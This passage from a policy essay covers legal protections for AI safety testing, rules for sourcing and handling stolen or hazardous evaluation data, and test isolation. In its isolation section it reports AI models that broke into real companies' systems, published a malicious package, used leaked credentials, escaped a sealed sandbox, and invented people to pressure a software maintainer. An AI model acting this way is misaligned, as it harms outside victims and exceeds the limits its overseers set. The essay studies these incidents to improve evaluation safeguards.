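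That assurance fits an ordinary image model better than it fits some safety tests. A tester might retrain an openly available model to produce illegal images, to find out how easily someone could strip its safeguards. The tester would then have adapted a model for the purpose the law forbids. The law provides defences for the intelligence agencies, for the regulator Ofcom, and for anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A company could try to rely on the last of these, but the defence might fail.

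The Act therefore also lets ministers create a technology testing defence. It would protect people authorised by the Secretary of State to test whether a technology can create prohibited material, or was made or adapted to do so. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the opposition that companies were "legally blocked" from such testing or faced significant legal risk (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). An earlier draft covered only child abuse image-generators, but the government widened it to include extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and text such as advice on grooming children.

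The Act does not specify who may be authorised. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and child-protection charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and has them removed. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, ministers could also authorise officials in their own departments. Parliament must approve the regulations but does not vote on who is authorised.

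The conditions of an authorisation are also left to the regulations, which may let ministers set them, change or withdraw the authorisation, and charge fees to recover costs. Testers who break the conditions could face a criminal fine. The government has promised to convene a group of experts to help design safeguards that protect sensitive data, guard against leaks and support researchers' wellbeing.

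Nobody can use the defence until the government makes regulations. The power to make them took effect on 29 June 2026, but the government appears not to have made any by late August. The image-generator offence was not in force by then either. If ministers bring the offence into force before the defence is ready, testers will face a new legal risk without the promised protection.

One useful condition would limit how many illegal images a test may create. If a model produced an illegal image in 1% of attempts, for example, a test of 10,000 attempts would create about 100, but a tester who stopped at the first would create only one. If a model produced none in 300 attempts, the tester could be 95% confident that its failure rate on that kind of attempt was below about 1%. A tester who stops early learns less about how often the safeguards fail, but one failure may be enough to show that they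 need work.

The defence covers only listed offences, and the list omits the same Act's offence of possessing pornographic images that appear to show real sexual activity with a child under 16. An authorised tester whose model made a photorealistic image might therefore have a defence to one charge but not to another. Ministers can close this gap by adding the offence to the list by regulation.

The power is also limited to tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material. A company testing how well its model recognises abuse images would probably fall outside it. So would evaluators who work with stolen passwords, malware or forged passports, because the list of offences includes none on computer misuse, data protection or identity documents. Ministers might try to add some, but the memorandum presents the power to amend the list as a way to keep up with changes in the law on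 prohibited images.

It is hard to predict how much abuse the defence would prevent. When it announced the defence, the government stressed that the Internet Watch Foundation's reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. The notes to the announcement show that the number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, although the most severe kind rose from 2,621 to 3,086. Mithani reports that many AI-generated abuse images come from open models trained on data that included real abuse images. Offenders who adapt these models will not apply for authorisation. The defence is more likely to improve products from companies that want to test them.

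### The United States

American law leaves testers with more uncertainty, because they cannot know in advance whether a model's output will be legal. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concludes that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated abuse material as speech, but not, for example, faked pornographic images of teenage girls. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that one federal statute covers computer-generated images even where no real child exists, but only if the images are legally obscene.

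Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argues that this risk deters companies from testing properly. She told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. The evidence is mostly testimony, since few companies discuss such tests in public. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said his organisation would do more of this work if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of its models performs badly, Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and view the material.

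Some companies do test. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts probe its models for child sexual exploitation, but did not describe how. Legal risk therefore seems to limit testing rather than prevent it, and outsiders cannot tell how much the limits matter.

Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow federal law that would let companies test their models for abuse material without fear of prosecution. The Justice Department could instead publish a "comfort letter" like its 2022 policy, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either. The department could also make private agreements, but it would have to negotiate them one company at a time. Arkansas already exempts adversarial testing from its own law, and in its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks other states for a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work. But a state exemption does not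 protect anyone from federal prosecution.

After xAI's chatbot Grok generated illegal sexual content, Pfefferkorn repeated her proposal in the New York Times and called for immediate hearings, as Newser reports. Several recent bills in Congress address related problems:

- The Safe Cloud Storage Act would protect approved cloud companies that store abuse material for law enforcement. According to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025), it moved from one chamber to the other in May 2026.
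- The PROACTIV AI Data Act, as described by Senator Cornyn's office, would give limited protection to AI companies that follow official advice on screening their training data and handle abuse images by accident.
- The STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue companies that host the material. MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026) reports that two senators were adding it to the annual defence bill.
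- The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Curtis and Schiff, would require a risk assessment before a company offers a chatbot to children. It would also forbid companies to knowingly or recklessly offer children a chatbot that depicts child sexual abuse.

The first two would protect companies that store illegal images or find them by accident, which is different from deliberately trying to make a model produce them. The last two would increase the pressure on companies to prevent abuse material. Without a testing exemption, a developer could be accused of recklessly releasing a model that it could not lawfully test in full.

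### Authorisation or a general safe harbour

A safe harbour protects anyone who meets its terms, without requiring an official's permission first. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI developers offer one voluntarily. They would promise not to sue outside researchers for testing their models in good faith, or suspend the researchers' accounts for it. Researchers need this protection because usage policies generally forbid requests for harmful output, even when the output would be legal, and developers can close the accounts of users who break the rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection.

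A developer's waiver of its right to sue does not shield researchers from criminal prosecution, so researchers who hold contraband also need the state to grant them legal protection.

| Route | Who is let in | Who is shut out | How it limits abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| British authorisation | Organisations that ministers approve | Anyone who cannot get or afford approval | Conditions, withdrawal and possible fines |
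| Federal safe harbour, as Pfefferkorn suggests | A company's employees and contractors | Researchers without a contract | A link to a known employer |
| Justice Department policy of 2022 | Anyone doing good-faith security research | People facing other charges or state prosecution | Prosecutors judge each case afterwards |
| Developer's promise | Outside researchers who follow its rules | Anyone whose test breaks the criminal law | The developer's own rules |

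The main fear about a safe harbour for abuse material is that an offender might pose as a safety tester. To address this, Pfefferkorn would protect only people who work for, or have a contract with, a particular company. That would make it harder to pose as a tester, but it would also let each company choose who examines its model. A company may be especially unwilling to hire an independent researcher who suspects that its safeguards are poor.

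Authorisation can allow testing by outsiders whom the developer did not choose. A charity such as the Internet Watch Foundation could test a model and report what it finds, even against the developer's wishes. But ministers could refuse to authorise their critics, and fees could exclude small research groups. Approval may also be slow, although the government says that leaving the details to regulations will let it authorise new testers promptly.

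Prior authorisation seems the better choice for abuse material, because a prosecutor who later finds that a tester acted in bad faith cannot undo the creation of the images, and because few organisations need to do this work. A large developer could test its own models, and one or two expert bodies could test for companies that lack the skill or facilities.

For password lists and malware, a general safe harbour makes more sense. Thousands of researchers study them, many already do so lawfully, and requiring a licence for each project would stop useful work. The terms could be strict about conduct, for example by forbidding testers from trying stolen passwords on real accounts or passing on personal data. Forged identity documents fall between the two. A forgery kept on a secure computer harms nobody, but a convincing one is valuable to criminals, so registration with limits on copying might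 be enough.

### Could an exemption shelter careless companies?

Some American politicians dislike making life easier for AI companies. Pfefferkorn says they believe safer testing would help "Big Tech", which ought to be punished instead. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law restricts testing and should change, but questions whether xAI much wants a safer model, since it markets Grok as "unfiltered". A company like that could cite its legal right to test as evidence of responsibility and then do little with the results.

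In the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, Rani Govender of the British children's charity NSPCC welcomes the testing defence but says it "cannot be optional", and asks for a duty on developers to use it. The power in the Act permits testing but does not require it, so a careless company can avoid the fees and the risk of a fine that a careful one accepts by testing.

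These critics are right that permission alone will not make a careless company take more care. But an exemption can be limited to testing. The British defence would cover acts done in the course of testing or in connection with it, so it would not protect a company that released a model and let customers make illegal images. A company could still stretch the words "in connection with", for example to justify keeping an archive of its model's illegal output, so the conditions would need to set deadlines for deletion.

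At present, a developer whose model produces abuse images can say that the law stopped it from checking. An exemption also removes that excuse for any developer that could have tested and chose not to. If a developer tested, found a weakness and released the model anyway, its records would show what it knew, but they help only if someone outside the company can see them. The Act does not require authorised testers to report their results to anyone, though ministers could make reporting a condition of authorisation.

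## Norms for building and running these evaluations

Several organisations have published rules for AI evaluators. Most cover what evaluators should disclose or keep secret, and hardly any cover where the test data came from.

### Rules that evaluators have already published

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information about biology tests by who may see it. The public gets the research question, the general method, the main results and an example question with hazardous details removed, such as the name of a virus. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, also get the full threat model and detailed methods. Private datasets go only to developers, evaluators and national security officials who need them for a decision. The brief has no rule on how to obtain a dataset.

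*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under these criteria, developers should say who wrote the answer key, what qualifications the writers had and whether anyone checked it. A developer could meet every criterion without disclosing that its questions came from a stolen file. One useful provision lets a developer leave hazardous details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body and publishes a statement from that body.

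SecureBio, the non-profit behind several biology tests, has published principles that mainly protect its independence and the secrecy of its tests. It keeps some tasks entirely to itself and checks whether models do better on the tasks it has shared, which could mean the shared tasks have leaked. It also promises to make every effort to follow the law. That would rule out some illicit data, but the principles do not mention where test data should come from.

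The closest thing to a rule on data origin comes from a working group of biology evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, convened by the non-profits NTI and Concordia AI. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (August 2026) limits members to discussing information that someone lawfully made public. This would exclude the RockYou password list, which anyone can download but nobody lawfully published. However, the limit covers only the group's meetings and documents, and does not restrict what members use to build their own tests.

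The Tech Coalition advises companies running child safety tests to use lawful material or a lawful substitute, and to decide in advance how they will report any illegal output. Its advice does not discuss whether material that is lawful to hold might still have come from a leak.

Official guidance has the same gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The document expressly leaves out how evaluators should build their own tests, but it tells them to look into how other people built the tests they borrow. Evaluators could easily ask where the data came from at the same time.

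### Before anyone collects the data

The procedure below would fill this gap. It combines safeguards that researchers and evaluators already use separately, but no organisation has adopted it as a whole.

The builder first records the data's provenance: who originally obtained it and how, who has handled it since, and whether anyone paid for it. A reviewer needs this to judge whether the people in the data expected privacy, whether a leaker may have altered it, and whether the company can lawfully hold it. Public data needs a record too, but for a well-known leak a few lines are enough, and the builder can note any gaps. If the gaps are so large that the file might contain contraband, the builder should not download it.

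Next, the builder shows that the test needs the data. In the request, the builder should state the decision that the test will inform, the score that would change that decision, and the less intrusive substitutes that failed, starting with synthetic data. McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to report which scores would indicate a dangerous capability and whether they chose those scores before the test, so this adds little work. Password researchers can cite their earlier evidence that they need real passwords, but it only supports tests of password guessing.

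The builder must not pay thieves, directly or through a broker, or tell them what data would be useful, because either would give them a reason to steal more. A security firm can sometimes protect victims by buying back its client's own stolen records, but an evaluator buying test material isn't protecting the people whose data it contains.

The request then goes to a reviewer outside the company who has the expertise to understand it and the power to refuse it. SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on its results and gives developers no control over its research. Similar terms would suit the reviewer, whose fee should be the same whether they approve or refuse the request. Companies will dislike the delay and having to show their plans to an outsider. Standing approval for routine uses of old password lists would help reduce the delay, and a confidentiality agreement would help protect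 the plans.

### Holding the data

Once the request is approved, the builder cuts the data to the minimum, ideally with a program that extracts the necessary fields before any person opens the file. If the victims may not know about the leak, the builder should arrange to warn them before deleting their addresses. Researchers who need personal details to study targeted password guessing can get them from consenting volunteers.

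Evaluators should keep only one encrypted copy of the data, limit access to a short list of people, and log each time someone opens it. Attackers do target evaluators. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and probed its public systems in May. The May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes that neither incident revealed sensitive information.

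When test data is stolen or hazardous, it is better to let others test their models on it without giving them the data. SecureBio does something similar when it runs its private tests for developers and gives them summary scores but no solutions. Supporters of open science would rather share test data so that others can check the results.

### Why the test has to be isolated

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One outside partner had built all the exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's earlier account of three of the incidents, identifies the partner as the security company Irregular.

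In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. If the builders had filled the test network with leaked passwords that still worked, a model with this kind of access could have tried them on their owners' accounts.

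In its July account, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe everything they reached was part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An evaluator therefore cannot count on the model to notice a mistake in the setup and stop. Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

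Evaluators cannot count on victims to notice intrusions. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not detected them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, although it had allowed internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of lasting harm. The institute now requires staff to justify internet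 access for each test.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

- The test runs without internet access by default, and the evaluator checks this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the test environment, under close human supervision.
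- The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot finish a task often looks for a way around it.
- The prompt says what the model may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.
- A monitor watches each run and stops it if the model goes out of bounds.

A test environment should never contain a live credential, meaning a password or key that still opens someone else's account, because even good isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

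Evaluators should not try such credentials themselves either. Demir's team did test the keys it found, but it was measuring how many working keys people had exposed. People evaluating AI can use invented accounts and passwords, as in CredLeakBench. If they find a stranger's key, they can ask the service that issued the key to check it.

### After the test

An evaluator who discovers that people are at risk should warn them, or warn the organisation that lost their data if there are too many to contact. After its incident, UK AISI told GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted. The Ledger survey showed that unexpected emails about a breach can worry people and make work for others. This is a good reason not to send a million emails about a leak from 2009, but evaluators should still warn people about a new one.

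The published results should state which leak was used, its date, what the builder removed and what the reviewer decided. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that disclosing methods helps readers interpret a result and judge its limits. Knowing the data's origin helps with both, since a reader who knows that a password list dates from 2009 can allow for its age. The Canadian institute would still withhold sensitive weapons and hacking datasets, according to a summary by UK AISI. If a company worries that naming a recent leak would send readers looking for it, it could give the name to an independent body and publish that body's statement, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest for hazardous details.

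Finally, the builder deletes the data on a date chosen before the test began. Without a date, someone will always think of a future use for the file. Scientists may object that they need the data to defend their results, and companies will want to compare this year's model with next year's. For an old public leak, the builder can keep the code, the scores and a digital fingerprint of the file, which lets anyone confirm that another copy is identical. For other stolen data, the reviewer could allow an extension for a specific dispute or comparison. SecureBio's private tasks are useful only if SecureBio keeps them, so an annual review would suit hazardous material of that kind better than automatic deletion.

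### Three requests and three decisions

These requests are invented, but each is a plausible thing for an AI developer to want.

| Question | Old password leak | Fresh customer database | Biology from published papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | A well-documented 2009 leak | An anonymous seller | Scientific journals |
| Have substitutes failed? | Yes, for large-scale guessing | No | No |
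| Would a thief benefit? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the builder remove what makes it dangerous? | Yes | No | Mostly, with proxy questions |
| Decision | Approve with conditions | Refuse | Approve proxy questions only |

A developer asks to use the RockYou list of leaked passwords to test whether its new model can write better password-guessing programs than the existing tools. It will restrict the model's help with password cracking if the model's programs guess at least five percentage points more of the test passwords than the best tool does.

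The reviewer approves the test because its score is tied to a decision, invented passwords would mainly test their inventor's assumptions, and downloading the list rewards nobody. The developer must keep only the passwords, run the test offline, name the list in its report and delete its copy after a year.

So many people have copied RockYou that the model may have seen its passwords in training, and the International Network warns that this can inflate a score. The reviewer therefore asks for a second test on about 2,000 passwords that paid volunteers have just stopped using. If the model's lead disappears on the second test, it probably came from memorized passwords.

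Someone who believes, as David Dittrich does, that stolen passwords remain private would want a formal waiver of consent before even this test. By approving the test, the reviewer in effect grants that waiver, assuming that most RockYou users would accept an anonymous study that never accesses their accounts.

Another developer wants to test how well its model writes personalised phishing emails. A seller on a criminal forum is offering a retailer's customer database that was stolen last week. The developer argues that criminals will soon feed the same records to AI models, so testing with those records would be more realistic than any alternative.

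The reviewer refuses because the payment would reward the thief and the test cannot work without the details that identify the customers. The developer also has not tried recruiting volunteers who would supply their own shopping histories and agree to receive a fake phishing email at some point in the next few months. If about 11% of 300 volunteers fell for the emails, as in the study of older people by Heiding and Lermen, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. This is enough to show whether the model is a major threat, but not to detect a small improvement over the previous model.

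After refusing the stolen data, the developer should tell the retailer and the police about the theft, because the retailer may not have discovered it. It should not buy a sample to prove that the theft happened.

A third company wants to pay virologists to turn 200 published papers into a test of whether a model can help grow dangerous viruses. The virologists would write 300 questions, along with a checked laboratory protocol for each virus.

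All the papers are lawfully public, so a rule about where data comes from would allow the whole project. But the checked protocols would be more useful to an attacker than the papers they came from. NTI's working group seems to recognise this risk, since it also forbids members to share biological protocols or anything that could materially increase the risk of misuse, with no exception for published material.

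The reviewer approves proxy questions about solving common laboratory problems but refuses the protocols. The company can ask again if the proxy questions fail to distinguish weak models from strong ones. The virologists must judge how sensitive each answer would be before they write it, and an outside evaluator will hold the answers and return only total scores. If the proxy questions work, the company loses little by doing without the protocols, though the SciHazard team, which released its own dataset in full, might think these restrictions excessive.

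### Who should enforce the rules

Voluntary reporting will probably not be enough. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three spring 2025 reports, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against the STREAM criteria. The reports were among the most detailed available, but all three missed the same seven of the 23 applicable criteria, and none included an example question. STREAM did not exist when the reports came out, so the companies had not promised to follow it. Still, the result suggests that some companies would leave a question about data origin blank if STREAM added one.

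Developers have more power over outside evaluators, who need access to unreleased models. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of such models after the incidents and resumed them with its new practices in place. It could also make rules on stolen data a condition of access. These rules would not restrain the developer's own staff, and anyone can test a freely downloadable model without permission. A developer could also use its conditions to keep out evaluators who might embarrass it, so the conditions should cover how evaluators handle data, not what they test or publish.

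The British incident shows that government evaluators need outside scrutiny too. UK AISI and Anthropic both asked METR to review their incidents, which was sensible, but such reviews happen only after something has gone wrong.

The most practical arrangement is probably to divide the work among developers, outside reviewers and governments. Developers would make the rules a condition of access. Outside reviewers would approve each use of illicit or hazardous data and publish a short statement with the results. Governments would require that statement from large developers and from their own institutes, and would decide who may handle contraband. The weakness of this arrangement is that developers would normally choose and pay their reviewers. A panel funded by all the large developers would be harder for any one of them to influence.

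### What careful testing costs

Criminals use stolen databases, working passwords and the open internet, so an evaluator who tests a model without them may underestimate what it could do for criminals. The Tech Coalition concedes that legal limits reduce what child safety tests can reveal. Evaluators are also under pressure to make their tests realistic. The International Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their test results hold under real-world conditions.

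Better design can avoid some of these drawbacks. UK AISI had allowed internet access so its agents could download tools, but a test environment could hold copies of common tools instead. A simulated version of PyPI would have let Anthropic observe Mythos 5's attack without infecting anyone. Registering a fictional company's web address would make the test more convincing and ensure that the address doesn't belong to a real company.

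A restricted test may still understate what a model can do. This is harder to avoid, but a developer can allow for it by acting on a lower score. If it would normally add safeguards at a 20% success rate, and the restricted test may understate success by five percentage points, it should add them at 15%. Some models will then get safeguards they did not need, so legitimate users will lose some help and the developer may lose some business. But the developer can remove unneeded safeguards later, while it cannot restore the privacy of people whose data leaks a second time.

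This only works if someone, such as a bank using its own records, has measured the gap. Until then, a low score on a restricted test is not a good enough reason to release a model without safeguards.
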